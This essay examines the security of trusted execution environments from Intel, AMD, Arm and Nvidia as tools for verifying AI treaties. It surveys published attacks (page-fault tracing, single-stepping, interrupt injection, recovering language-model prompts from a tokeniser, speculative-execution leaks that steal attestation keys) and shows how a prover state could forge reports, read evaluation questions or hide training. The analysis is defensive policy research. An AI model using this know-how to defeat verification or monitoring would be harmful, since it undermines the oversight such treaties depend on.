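# The security record of trusted execution environments and what it means for verifying AI treaties

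## What enclaves promise and what a treaty would ask of them

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a region of a processor that the hardware shields from the machine's owner. It can hold one program or a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. Intel, AMD, Arm and Nvidia all sell or license chip designs with some version of it. On servers, its main use is cloud computing, where customers want to rent a machine without letting the provider read their data. Writers on AI policy have also proposed using this hardware to let one state check what another does with its AI chips.

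Suppose two states agree to run only AI models that both have approved. One of them has a data centre with 10,000 AI chips and declares that the centre is used only to serve approved models to users. The other wants to check this, but the first will not hand over its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or let foreign engineers read its users' conversations. Instead, each machine sends out a signed report containing a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and the version of its firmware. The state being checked is called the prover, and the party that checks is the verifier. The verifier can easily check the signature, but it is much harder to determine whether a valid signature means the declaration is true.

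As of late 2026, no agreement of this kind is in force. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) described the international proposals as still at a conceptual or early negotiation stage.

### From isolation to a signed report

On an ordinary rented server, the operator's software has more privileges than the tenant's. The operator's hypervisor, which creates and schedules virtual machines, manages their memory and can therefore read it. Enclave hardware removes that privilege, first by refusing access. The white paper that introduced AMD's current design (AMD, 2020) describes a table that records the owner of each four-kilobyte page of memory. The processor checks the table before any write, and a hypervisor that tries to write to an enclave's page gets an error.

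Refusing access protects data only inside the chip, though. Most memory sits on separate modules, which anyone with physical access to the machine can reach. The processor therefore also encrypts the data it sends to those modules, using a key that it generates itself and that software cannot read.

Encrypted memory can offer up to three guarantees. Confidentiality means an outsider cannot read the data. Integrity means an outsider cannot change the data without the processor detecting it. Freshness means the processor reads back the latest version written. Without freshness, an attacker could copy an encrypted block on Monday and put it back on Friday, and because the block is genuine, it would still decrypt correctly. If it held a running total of chip-hours used, the total would revert to Monday's. Intel's first enclaves had all three guarantees. Later server designs gave up freshness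 so enclaves could grow to the size of a server's memory. They also use deterministic encryption, under which the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, so someone watching the ciphertext can tell when a value recurs.

None of this tells a distant verifier which program the enclave holds. The hardware identifies the program by taking a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the software does. A measurement covers only what the designers chose to feed into it, so an unmeasured feature flag or start-up argument can change what a program does while its hash stays the same. An audit of WhatsApp's enclave design by the security firm Trail of Bits put heavy weight on incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria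 Z, 2026), an essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI.

Attestation lets a verifier outside the machine check an enclave's measurement. Intel's white paper on TDX, its virtual-machine enclaves, describes the sequence. The verifier sends a request, which should contain a fresh random number so that the prover cannot answer with an old report. Software in the enclave passes the request to an Intel-written module, which gets a report from the processor. The report contains the enclave's measurement, the version numbers of the firmware underneath, and any data the enclave attaches. The processor seals the report with a code that only the same machine can check. A small separate enclave checks the code and signs the report with the attestation key, a secret key whose signatures outsiders can verify. The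 verifier then compares the measurement in the signed report with the one it expected.

A signature shows only that the signer held a key. A chain of certificates ending at the vendor ties that key to a real chip. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the factory burns a unique identity key into fuses on each Nvidia chip and destroys all other copies. At each full reset, the chip generates an attestation key, and the identity key signs a certificate for it. Further certificates connect the identity key to Nvidia's root certificate, and the verifier must also check whether Nvidia has revoked any of them. Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds a certified key, or can certify a new one, can sign a valid report about any software without having the chip.

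The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. For TDX, this includes the processor and its microcode (updatable low-level code through which vendors repair some hardware flaws), Intel's module, the loader that installs the module, and the enclave that signs attestations. After a repair, Intel has machines create a new attestation key so that a verifier can tell which ones have been repaired. Outsiders can inspect only some parts of the trusted computing base. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together Nvidia's design from scattered documents and experiments on the one open-source component, and relies on informed speculation for the rest.

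For AI work, attestation must also cover the graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computing and sit outside the central processor. Usually, software in a confidential virtual machine (an enclave that holds a whole virtual machine) agrees on an encryption key with the GPU and checks the GPU's attestation before letting programs run on it. The verifier then has two reports to check together, one backed by the processor's vendor and one by Nvidia, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes for Intel processors.

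### The products

*BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) compares what memory encryption guarantees in the main processor designs. The last three columns of the Intel and AMD rows below follow that comparison. AMD's *SEV-SNP Overview* lists only confidentiality for the company's earlier products, from 2017, and SEV-SNP later added protection against tampering.

| Technology | What it protects | First release | Confidentiality | Integrity | Freshness |
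|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX, original | One program | 2015, 6th-generation Core | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intel SGX, scalable server version | One program | 2021, 3rd-generation Xeon | Yes | No | No |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | 2023, some 4th-generation Xeon | Yes | Yes | No |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | 2021, 3rd-generation EPYC | Yes | Against software only | No |
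| Arm TrustZone | A "secure world" beside the ordinary operating system | By 2008 | Access control only | Access control only | Access control only |
| Nvidia GPU confidential computing | Work on the GPU and its traffic with the processor | 2023 early access, 2024 general | Encrypted link; GPU memory disputed | Authenticated link; access control in GPU memory | Replay protection on the link; access control in GPU memory |

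De Meulemeester and colleagues mark integrity as missing for AMD, although AMD promises that an enclave reading its private memory will see the value it last wrote or get an error. The ownership table enforces that rule against hostile software. But once someone can handle the memory modules, protection depends on the encryption, which does not itself detect altered data.

It is unclear whether Nvidia encrypts the memory on its newer GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory and the older Hopper GPUs do not, though no cloud company then offered a Blackwell B100 in confidential mode for testing. *CloakLM* (2026) states that both generations hold model weights in plaintext behind access control, because encrypting them would slow every memory access too much. The safer assumption for a treaty designer is that the memory is unencrypted. Traffic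 between linked Hopper GPUs is unencrypted, while Blackwell encrypts it, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025). Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* now advertises the same protection across a whole rack of its Rubin chips.

### What the vendors leave out

Each vendor publishes a threat model, a description of the attackers it means to stop. These threat models are ambitious about software attacks. AMD assumed that the hypervisor running its first enclaves might have bugs but was not malicious. With SEV-SNP, AMD treats the hypervisor, the start-up firmware, device drivers and neighbouring virtual machines as malicious and possibly working together.

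The promises are weakest against physical attacks. In the same paper, AMD covers the theft of memory chips for later analysis but excludes attacks on the memory bus while the machine runs, because they need "a significant level of local access and resources". A state with its own data centre has both. When De Meulemeester and colleagues reported a new attack of this type, AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it would not release a fix because the attack fell outside its published threat model. A month later, Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025) also kept interposer attacks out of scope. These attacks use a small circuit board between the processor and memory module to watch or alter the traffic.

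Intel's notice is not quite consistent with its TDX white paper, which claims some defence against capturing and modifying memory traffic and excludes only replay, in which an attacker returns old data. Intel promised memory encryption "with replay protection" in an older SGX manual, but those words are missing from the current product page. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* lists replay among the kinds of tampering that the hardware detects on a TDX machine, without Intel's exception for physical attacks.

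Nvidia aims to stop "basic" physical attacks but not "sophisticated" ones. Nertney and Mandakolathur state the goal that interposers on the memory bus should leak nothing. But they rely on the processor vendor to protect data in the server's main memory, so Nvidia's promise for that bus can be no stronger than Intel's or AMD's.

The *Generic Threat Model* from Trusted Firmware, the project that maintains the reference firmware for Arm chips, includes attackers who tap external buses with common equipment. It excludes those who rewire the chip with an ion beam, dissolve its packaging or analyse its power use. It also treats physical attacks on servers as unlikely, which is reasonable for a company's server room but not for a treaty.

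The other large exclusion is side channels, which leak information through timing, access patterns, power or similar traces instead of through outputs. One source of such traces is speculative execution, in which a processor does work ahead of time based on a guess and discards it if the guess was wrong. Intel writes on its current SGX page that the technology "is not designed to handle side channel attacks" and leaves the defence to whoever writes the enclave's program. AMD likewise expects sensitive code, such as cryptographic libraries, to include its own defences. Trusted Firmware gives timing leaks its highest risk score and marks the countermeasures as not implemented.

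AMD also chooses not to defend against fingerprinting, in which the host uses an enclave's access patterns to work out which program is running inside. AMD reasons that customers care more about protecting their data than about hiding which software they run. That may well be true of a database, but if a verifier runs surprise tests inside an enclave on the prover's machine, the prover could use fingerprinting to detect when a test is under way.

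No vendor of these enclaves promises that an enclave will run, because the operator can always shut it down. A treaty would therefore have to count a missing report against the prover. Otherwise, the easiest way to cheat would be to shut the enclave down repeatedly without explanation.

All these lists rest on an economic idea that ARM (2009) stated plainly in its TrustZone white paper. Any security can be broken with enough time and money, so a designer should aim to make a given attack require a certain number of days and dollars. ARM expected most attackers to then move on to an easier target, but a state that wants to evade a treaty has no other target.

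### Three jobs for an enclave under a treaty

The most direct proposal is to attest workloads, as in the 10,000-chip data centre. In Gloria Z's sketch, the prover keeps a log of declarations, each stating that a given model produced a given output from a given input at a given time, with hashes in place of anything secret. Approved software in an enclave writes the log, and attestation shows the verifier that the enclave is running that software.

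Such a scheme would be incomplete even with perfect hardware, because a report covers one virtual machine and nothing prevents the operator from starting a second one next to it. Gloria Z roughly estimates the risk. If each of 10,000 GPUs performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, 1% of them perform 10¹⁷ together. They would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict training limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, in 10⁷ seconds, or less than four months. Enclaves can make declarations trustworthy, but a treaty would need another way to show that the declarations are complete.

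The second use of enclaves is evaluation. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how one country might test another's model when neither trusts the other with its secrets. The enclave would run only code that both countries had approved, and neither would see the other's material. Comparing measurements would show whether the model being tested is the one in use. MIRI's *Summary* of their work gives the example of a state that tries to substitute a weaker model for the test.

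Enclaves could also host recomputation, in which the verifier picks a sample of declared jobs and has them rerun to see whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart would do this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, but they call such a facility "a tall order". Confidential virtual machines are a possible substitute.

The harm from a broken enclave depends on the job and on which property fails. If secrecy fails in the attested data centre, the verifier may lose very little. The prover usually owns the models there, so by breaking its own enclave it mostly reads its own secrets, though users lose their privacy from the operator. In an evaluation on the prover's machine, the prover could read the test questions and train its model to pass them. If the evaluation runs on the verifier's machine, the prover could lose its weights, perhaps its most valuable asset. Recomputation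 carries the same risk for every sampled job, including training code and data.

Losing attestation does more harm to the treaty's purpose. A prover that can forge reports can present a log that shows only approved work while its chips train something else. It can also have a harmless model evaluated in place of the real one. If the recomputation cluster is on its territory, the prover can report matches that never occurred. In each case the signature is valid, so the verifier has no reason to look further.

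The two losses also differ in how they affect the verifier's existing records. Leaked weights harm their owner immediately and permanently, but the records remain as accurate as before. A forged attestation casts doubt on every report signed with the same key since forgery became possible, including the honest ones, and often nobody will know when that was.

An attestation key is itself a secret, so an attacker who obtains a leaked key can forge attestation reports. Forged reports can in turn expose other secrets, because data owners rely on the reports when deciding whether to release them. In the sequence that AMD recommends to cloud customers, the customer checks the attestation before sending confidential data to the machine, so a host that can fake the report will receive the data.

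### When the owner is a state

When Intel brought out TDX, Google (2023) reviewed it for use in its cloud and reported the defects it found to Intel for repair. Google wanted to be able to assure customers that it could not read their data even with full control of the host. A cloud provider has its own reasons to want this protection to work, and it would lose business if customers learned that it had bypassed the protection.

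A state under a treaty is in nearly the opposite position. It owns the building and decides who enters. It can buy the same chip models the treaty relies on, practise on them in private and ruin as many as it likes before it touches a monitored one. If it finds a defect, it has good reason to keep it secret. It can also use fault injection, which means deliberately making a chip compute wrongly, for example by disturbing its voltage or clock. Some of these faults reveal keys. Treaty designers may be able to count on some restraint, because such a state is probably a covert adversary, one that cheats only if the chance of being caught is low enough.

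States may also have influence over the vendors. The certificate chains end at Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which are all American companies, and Scher and Thiergart ask readers to imagine an agreement between the United States and China. Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors from one country would likely be unacceptable. Checking reports also depends on the vendor, since Nvidia's online service is the main way to check those from its GPUs. Nertney notes that a site cut off from the internet can check reports locally, but its list of revoked certificates may be outdated.

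People who favour verification disagree about how serious these problems are. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Gloria Z accepts that current enclaves are not secure enough for a treaty but regards the known flaws as fixable, and worries more that nobody outside the vendors can audit the hardware. Ansari proposes a lower standard, under which governance hardware need not be impossible to break but should be tamper-evident, meaning that it shows afterwards that someone opened it. International nuclear inspectors similarly rely on detection. Some designs go further and are tamper-responding, meaning that they erase their secrets when opened. Ansari's standard seems the more realistic one for a covert adversary, but it requires inspectors to examine the hardware inside the prover's data centres.

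## Attacks by the operating system: page tables, interrupts and single-stepping

Tamper-evident hardware would not reveal every attack, because the operator can learn a lot about an enclave without opening the machine. The enclave runs under the operator's operating system or hypervisor, which decides where the enclave's data sits in memory and when the enclave runs. Encryption hides the data but not the order in which the enclave uses its memory, and that order often depends on the data.

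### What page faults reveal

A processor looks up the location of each four-kilobyte page of memory in a page table. The operating system maintains this table because it shares memory among many programs. When memory runs short, it moves some pages to disk and marks them absent. If a program tries to use an absent page, the processor pauses the program and raises a page fault, and the operating system fetches the page and lets the program continue. The operating system has to know which page to fetch, so even with SGX the processor gives it the page number, though not the exact address.

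*Controlled-Channel Attacks* (Xu, Cui and Peinado, 2015) showed how a hostile operating system could use page faults to infer a program's data. The attacker starts with a copy of the program, which is often public, and looks for places where it behaves differently for different data. The paper's simplest example is a function that greets men and women differently. If the two greetings are on separate pages, the operating system marks both pages absent and waits to see which faults. It logs the fault, restores access to that page, removes access to the previous one so that the next visit there also faults, and resumes the program. Many functions share a page, but the attacker can usually tell them apart by the order of the faults, and a sequence of two or three pages was typically enough.

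Xu and colleagues tried this on two research systems, Haven and InkTag, which were designed to protect ordinary programs from the operating system. Haven relied on SGX, although the test machine had an older processor without it. While a font library drew the text of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, they recovered all 39,719 words correctly in each of ten runs. They also recovered 88% of the words exactly from a spell checker running in Haven, and recognisable outlines of photographs from an image decoder. Each attack needed only one run of the program because page faults are unambiguous, whereas most side-channel attacks of the time had to average over many runs to remove noise. The attack slowed the programs down, and drawing the whole book on Haven took 19 seconds instead of 5.

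### Reading a key from the faults

The same method can extract a cryptographic key. To sign a message with RSA, a widely used signature scheme, a computer raises a number x to a secret power d and keeps the remainder after dividing by a public number. The textbook routine, square-and-multiply, starts with a result of 1 and goes through the binary digits of d from left to right. For each digit it squares the result, and if the digit is 1, it then multiplies the result by x.

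Suppose the squaring code is on page S, the multiplication code is on page M, and the loop that calls them is on a third page. If d is 11, which is 1011 in binary, the routine runs as follows (leaving out the division).

| Digit of d | Operations | Result so far | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Square, multiply | x | S, M |
| 0 | Square | x² | S |
| 1 | Square, multiply | x⁵ | S, M |
| 1 | Square, multiply | x¹¹ | S, M |

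The program returns to the loop's page between operations, so two squarings in a row produce two separate faults on S. With the loop's page left out, the log is S M S S M S M. Each S begins a new digit, which is 1 if an M follows and 0 if not, so the exponent is 1011. A real 2,048-bit exponent would produce a log of roughly 3,000 entries, which the attacker would decode in the same way after a single signature.

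A programmer could close this leak by multiplying every time and discarding the result when the digit is 0, as long as the code chooses between results without branching. Putting both routines and the loop on one page would be easier, so that the operating system no longer sees any movement between pages. That would stop the attack just described, but not an attacker who can count instructions.

### One instruction at a time

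The operating system also controls the timer that interrupts programs so that others can run. *SGX-Step* (Van Bulck, Piessens and Strackx, 2017) describes an open-source tool of the same name that uses this timer to interrupt an enclave after every instruction. A single instruction is normally too brief for a timer to hit reliably, so attackers first slow it down, for example by clearing the processor's stored address translations, which makes the instruction wait for a new lookup.

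Counting the steps between page faults shows which path the program took within a page. In the RSA example, a digit of 1 takes more instructions than a digit of 0, even if all the code is on one page. Padding the shorter path may not help, because single-stepping can distinguish two paths of equal length if they access memory at different points (Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth, 2024, *TDXdown*). Some attacks on speculative execution also use single-stepping, to pause the enclave at the right moment.

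### The same methods against whole virtual machines

In attacks on a confidential virtual machine, the hypervisor is the attacker instead of the operating system. AMD's SEV-SNP leaves the hypervisor in control of the timer and a second layer of page tables. *SEV-Step* (Wilke, Wichelmann and colleagues, 2023) introduced a single-stepping tool for AMD machines. In *CounterSEVeillance*, published a year later by researchers from Graz University of Technology and two Fraunhofer institutes, the hypervisor single-steps an SEV-SNP virtual machine and reads the processor's performance counters after each step. These counters record events such as cache misses, and they reveal which way each branch went and how long each division took. According to SecurityWeek's *New CounterSEVeillance and TDXDown Attacks Target AMD and Intel TEEs*, the researchers extracted a full 4,096-bit RSA key from one signature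 within minutes.

Intel designed TDX with these attacks in mind. The hypervisor can enter an enclave only through Intel's module. After each interrupt, the module checks whether the program has advanced only a few bytes and whether fewer than 4,096 ticks have passed on the processor's time counter. If both are true, the module treats the interrupt as an attack, blocks further interrupts and runs a random number of extra instructions, up to 32, before it returns control.

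TDXdown defeated the check by slowing the processor. The time counter ticks at a constant rate, but the hypervisor sets the speed of the core. On a chip with a base speed of 2,800 MHz, slowing the core to 800 MHz made a single instruction, together with entry and exit, take more than 4,096 ticks, so the module classed the interrupt as harmless. Wilke and colleagues stepped through 1.26 million instructions of a test program without a counting error.

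The random extra instructions leaked information too. The module runs them one at a time and accesses the same control data for each, so the hypervisor can count these accesses from another core by watching the cache, the fast on-chip memory that enclaves share with other software. Wilke and colleagues used the two techniques against ECDSA, a signature scheme in which partial knowledge of the random number behind each signature can reveal the long-term key. They recovered one key from the OpenSSL library after 170,000 signatures in 94 minutes, and another from the wolfSSL library after 700,000 signatures in 56 minutes. Only some elliptic curves leak enough for this to work.

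Intel rated the single-stepping flaw as low severity and replaced the time check with a count of executed instructions. In 2025, Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues got past the new version in *TDXploit*. They ran their own confidential virtual machine to work out the state of the random number generator, which let them predict how many extra instructions would run. Their accuracy was above 99.99%, higher than without any defence. Each step took about 3.7 milliseconds, so a million instructions would take about an hour, and a program that enforces time limits could notice the delay.

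### Injected interrupts

A hypervisor also delivers interrupts to the virtual machines it hosts, since they depend on it for signals from disks and network cards. In two attacks in 2024, Schlüter and colleagues exploited this by sending interrupts when no real device would have. Both attacks used page faults to find the right moment.

Heckler worked against SEV-SNP and TDX. It injected an interrupt that made the victim's own operating system run a handler that changes a processor register. If this happens just as a login program reads the result of a password check, a failed check can count as a success. Heckler got past authentication this way in OpenSSH, the standard remote login program, and in sudo, which grants administrator rights. WeSee targeted only SEV-SNP. It faked the exception that a confidential virtual machine raises when it needs to exchange data with the hypervisor, and the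 victim's handler then copied data in or out as the attacker chose. WeSee obtained encryption keys for network connections, altered firewall rules and opened a command line with full privileges.

Linux developers responded with patches. For a treaty, these attacks were worse than the side channels because they let the operator control the enclave as well as observe it. CacheWarp and StackWarp, two attacks on AMD processors, also interfere with what the enclave computes. A measurement taken when the machine starts would not change if the operator broke in later, so the verifier would keep receiving valid reports.

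### Reading prompts from an AI model

An attacker who cannot single-step an enclave can still trace its page faults. On TDX, the hypervisor cannot edit an enclave's page table, but Intel's module lets it block and unblock pages so that it can move them or transfer the virtual machine to another computer. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) used this function to force faults, then used traces in the cache to find which 64-byte blocks of a page the enclave had touched. The hypervisor gets only zeros when it tries to read the enclave's memory, but the attempt takes longer if the enclave has recently used that block.

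The attackers targeted a language model's tokeniser, which converts text into the numbers the model works with. The tokeniser looks up each fragment of text in a large table, and the location of the matching entry reveals the fragment. The attackers first had to find the table in memory, which took about six hours and thousands of their own prompts. They could then recover a user's prompt from a single trace.

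They tested the attack with 500 one-sentence questions and used another language model to clean up the output. With Meta's Llama 3.2, the recovered text was on average 91.5% similar to the original, and 287 questions were recovered perfectly. With Google's Gemma 3, the average similarity was 94.2%, and 316 were recovered perfectly. The attack requires the model's vocabulary, which is usually public, but not its weights. Confidential computing on the GPU does not protect against it, because tokenisation normally takes place on the central processor.

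These were small models on a virtual machine with one processor core, and a busy server would probably be harder to trace. Still, a prover could use this method to learn the secret test questions when an evaluation runs on its own machine. The verifier could make the attack harder by not letting the prover send prompts to the same running program, since the attack relied on such prompts to find the table.

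### Whose job is the defence?

The chip-level defences deal mainly with single-stepping. For SGX, Intel and academic researchers published *AEX-Notify* in 2023. It lets an enclave load what its next instruction needs after each interrupt, which removes the slowdown that single-stepping relies on. The enclave's software must include a special handler to do this. *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (Wilke, 2025) points out that neither AEX-Notify nor the TDX defence stops page-fault tracing.

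The more general remedy is constant-time code, in which neither the sequence of instructions nor the memory addresses depend on secret data. It does not defeat all known side-channel attacks, although TDXdown, by Wilke and colleagues, says it does. Wilke's dissertation describes attacks on SEV-SNP that extracted keys from constant-time code by watching the encrypted memory change. Constant-time code is also hard to get right. Other researchers had noticed the ECDSA leak before TDXdown exploited it, but dismissed it as negligible.

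When TDXRay appeared, AMD and Intel again left the defence to application developers. Intel states in its notice *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the enclave can mitigate the attack if it follows Intel's guidance. AMD, in its notice *TDXRay* (2026), places such techniques outside the SEV-SNP threat model and recommends constant-time algorithms. AMD plans to shield performance counters, starting with its Zen 5 processors. Intel declined to stop instruction counting in the TDX module and referred developers to its guidance. OpenSSL acknowledged the ECDSA leak and began work on a fix, but it does not issue vulnerability identifiers for side channels that require access to the same physical machine.

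Developers of AI systems could follow this advice in part. A dense language model performs much the same arithmetic whatever the input, so its core leaks less than a spell checker does. To fix the tokeniser, Hornetz and colleagues replaced its lookup table with one whose access pattern does not depend on the input. Lookups became 52 to 369 times slower but still took only microseconds, much less than the model needs to process a short prompt.

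Text can leak from several places besides the tokeniser. *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) recovered both input and output text through the cache from models running on a local machine. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Mirsky and colleagues, 2026) recovered text from the component that turns a model's output back into text. Mixture-of-experts models add another possible leak, because they use only some of their parts for each token and the choice depends on the input. A confidential virtual machine also contains an entire operating system, and Wilke considers it infeasible to rewrite all of that as constant-time code. AI workloads are harder to protect than cryptographic code, in which only a few known bytes are secret. In an AI workload, the secret may be every prompt or a whole training set, and it passes through most of the software.

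A verifier could reasonably ask for hardened code in a small, fixed evaluation program that both states have inspected. Hardening seems much less realistic for recomputation, where the prover's own training software would have to run unchanged. The enclave could also watch for signs of tracing, such as an unusual number of page faults. That might deter a covert adversary, although Xu and colleagues warned that an attacker could stop before the delays became suspicious, and ordinary memory management could set off false alarms. The simplest improvement would be for Intel to let confidential virtual machines switch off the TDX function that allows the hypervisor to block their pages. Many of them never need their pages moved while they run, but Hornetz and colleagues found that TDX offers no way to disable the function.

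## Secrets leaked by speculative execution

Constant-time code hides which addresses an enclave uses, but it does not help if an attacker can read what those addresses contain. From 2018 onwards, researchers found several ways to read them through speculative execution, often without needing a flaw in the enclave's own program. Vendors mostly leave it to software developers to defend against page-fault tracing, but they have generally accepted these leaks as flaws in their chips and issued fixes, usually as microcode updates.

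### How discarded work leaves traces

When a processor runs instructions speculatively, it may guess which way a branch will go or assume that a read will be allowed. If it is wrong, it discards the results and the program never receives them. But the discarded instructions may already have brought data into the cache, and the processor does not undo that. Schwarz, Van Bulck and colleagues (2019) note in *ZombieLoad* that designers assumed for many years that programs could not see such internal changes.

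An attacker can use the cache to recover a secret from discarded instructions. The attacker first clears a 256-slot array from the cache. Suppose the discarded instructions then briefly hold a secret byte with the value 77. They cannot save the byte, but they can use it to choose which slot to read, and that read loads slot 77 into the cache. The attacker then times a read from each slot. Slot 77 is much faster to read than the others, so the byte was 77. The attacker repeats this for the next byte.

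Memory encryption does not prevent these leaks, because the caches and buffers inside the chip hold plaintext and are also used by other software. Privacy therefore depends on the processor blocking other programs from reading the enclave's data. To save time, some processors pass the data on first and enforce the block only when the instruction completes.

### Foreshadow

Meltdown, an attack published in early 2018, used this gap to read the operating system's memory from an ordinary program. It failed against SGX because the processor responds to a forbidden read of enclave memory by returning a dummy value instead of causing a fault. Later that year, *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) showed how to get the real value.

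The attack reads data from the L1 cache, the smallest and fastest cache in a processor core, so the attacker first has to get the secret into that cache. SGX lets the operating system move enclave pages out of protected memory and back. When a page returns, the processor decrypts it and leaves the whole page in the L1 cache as plaintext, so the attacker can get the secret there without the enclave running.

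Next, the attacker marks the page absent in the page table, as in the page-fault attacks, and tries to read from it. The processor checks for absent pages before it applies the SGX rule that would return the dummy value. It uses the address still in the page table to look in the L1 cache before raising a page fault. If the data is there, the next instructions receive it and use it to choose a slot in the array. The processor then discards their results and raises the fault, and the attacker times reads from the slots.

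An attacker could read an enclave's entire memory by repeating these steps. With SGX-Step, the single-stepping tool, the attacker could also read the enclave's registers at any point in the program. The attacker did not need to know the enclave's code, and the basic version of the attack worked without administrator rights. According to Van Bulck and colleagues, Intel confirmed that the flaw affected all its Core processors with SGX at the time.

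Foreshadow could only read memory, but this was enough to break attestation. The enclave that signs SGX's attestation reports is itself software, written by Intel, so the attack could read its memory too. Between uses, that enclave keeps the attestation key on disk, encrypted with a sealing key that the processor derives from the enclave's identity and a secret in the chip. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) describes extracting the sealing key, using it to decrypt the attestation key, and signing false reports that Intel's own verification service accepted. Intel's experts had written the signing enclave to erase sensitive data as soon as possible, but this did not stop the attack.

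A single stolen key put every SGX machine's reports in doubt, because Intel had designed attestation to protect users' privacy by hiding which machine had signed a report. Until Intel revoked the key, a verifier could not tell reports signed with it from those of uncompromised machines. An attacker with the sealing key could also alter data that an enclave had stored on disk and reseal it without the enclave detecting the change. Under a treaty, a prover could rewrite a stored log of declarations this way.

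The attack also leaves little evidence. Van Bulck and colleagues say that typical log files would not record it and that an attacker with full control of the machine could edit the logs anyway.

After researchers reported Foreshadow, Intel found related flaws that exposed operating systems and other virtual machines as well as enclaves. Intel's fix combined software updates with microcode that empties the L1 cache when the processor leaves an enclave. The researchers called Foreshadow "a microarchitectural implementation bug" and said SGX's design was sound. Anjuna, a company that helps customers use SGX, quoted this as good news. A chip can follow the SGX design without having this bug, but a verifier has to rely on the chips that vendors build, and more implementation bugs soon followed.

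### The buffers behind the cache

When a core needs data that is not in its L1 cache, the data arrives through a small holding area called the line fill buffer. Emptying the L1 cache does not empty this buffer. Schwarz and colleagues had told Intel that Foreshadow also worked on data in the fill buffer, so a fix based on the L1 cache was incomplete. Other researchers later showed that a slightly modified Foreshadow could also obtain data from the outermost cache.

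In 2019, two attacks called RIDL and ZombieLoad read the fill buffer directly. On many Intel processors, hyperthreading lets one core run two programs at once, sharing a fill buffer. If a read can't complete normally, for example because of a fault, the processor may briefly give it old data from the buffer, even if it belongs to the other program. *New Models for Understanding and Reasoning about Speculative Execution Attacks* (2020) notes that RIDL could also take data from the load ports, which carry values into the core.

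Unlike in Foreshadow, the attacker cannot choose which address to read and gets whatever data the core has recently loaded. *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* (2020) compares this to drinking from a firehose. To pick out the data they wanted, Schwarz and colleagues used ordinary side channels to work out when the victim was handling it. They extracted sealing keys from Intel's signing enclave, which again exposed the attestation key.

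Intel's new microcode overwrites the buffers whenever a core enters or leaves an enclave. This does not protect against a program running alongside the enclave on the same core, so Schwarz and colleagues concluded that users also had to turn hyperthreading off. Clearing a buffer works if the processor does it thoroughly. A related attack, Fallout, read the store buffer, which holds data on its way to memory. The survey explains that Fallout failed against SGX because the processor already emptied that buffer.

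SGAxe, published in 2020 by Stephan van Schaik and colleagues, got around the new repair. When a core needs space in its L1 cache, it pushes older data out, and some of that data passes through the fill buffer. An attacker could therefore wait until the processor had overwritten the buffer and then force the enclave's data back into it. The researchers extracted attestation keys from machines with all of Intel's earlier repairs installed. Intel issued more microcode and had machines obtain new attestation keys.

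CrossTalk, also published in 2020 by researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, works across cores, so turning off hyperthreading would not have stopped it. Some instructions, including those that fetch random numbers from the chip's generator, send their results through a buffer that all the cores share. The researchers used this buffer to read random numbers requested by an enclave on another core. Because they recovered the entire random number used in an ECDSA signature, they could work out the enclave's signing key from that signature alone. Intel's fix blocks other cores from the buffer while it handles random numbers and SGX keys, then clears the buffer. Less sensitive instructions still use the buffer as before.

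Downfall showed in 2023 that some of the chips Intel had built to resist the earlier attacks had a similar flaw in another part of the processor. Daniel Moghimi, a researcher at Google, studied the gather instruction, which collects values from scattered places in memory. The instruction could briefly return old data from the registers that a core uses for wide calculations, which exposed that data to other programs sharing the core. Many programs use these registers to copy or encrypt data. Moghimi stole encryption keys from another virtual machine and showed that data inside SGX enclaves could leak too. Intel's microcode stops the gather instruction from passing on data early.

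### Planted values and a leak without speculation

Load Value Injection (LVI) reversed the direction of these attacks in 2020. The attacker puts a chosen value into one of the processor's buffers and then makes one of the enclave's reads fail. For a moment, the enclave works with the attacker's value as if it had read that value from its own memory. If the enclave uses the value as an address, it may load a secret and leave a trace of it in the cache.

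Intel's earlier repairs did not prevent this attack, and one of them enabled a new version of it. With that repair, some newer processors returned zeros instead of leftover data when a read failed. The researchers used those zeros as the planted value, replacing some of the numbers an enclave used for AES encryption, and the output revealed its key. Because almost any read could be a target, the main repair had to be in software. Compilers can make the processor wait for the real value by inserting an instruction after each vulnerable read, but developers have to rebuild their enclaves to get this protection.

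AMD processors can also use planted values. According to AMD, researchers injected values into the registers used for wide calculations, though AMD's notice is not about enclaves. The researchers first reported this as a new flaw, but AMD classified it as a variant of one from 2021. A count of known flaws can therefore understate how often researchers find new ways to exploit them.

ÆPIC Leak, published in 2022 by Pietro Borrello and colleagues, exposed data without using speculation. Processors have a controller that handles interrupts, and the operating system can read its settings as if they were a page of memory. Only some of the bytes on that page have a defined meaning. On several recent Intel chips, reading the others returned leftover data from a queue between the second- and third-level caches. The processor returned this data as an ordinary result, so the attacker did not have to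 time anything.

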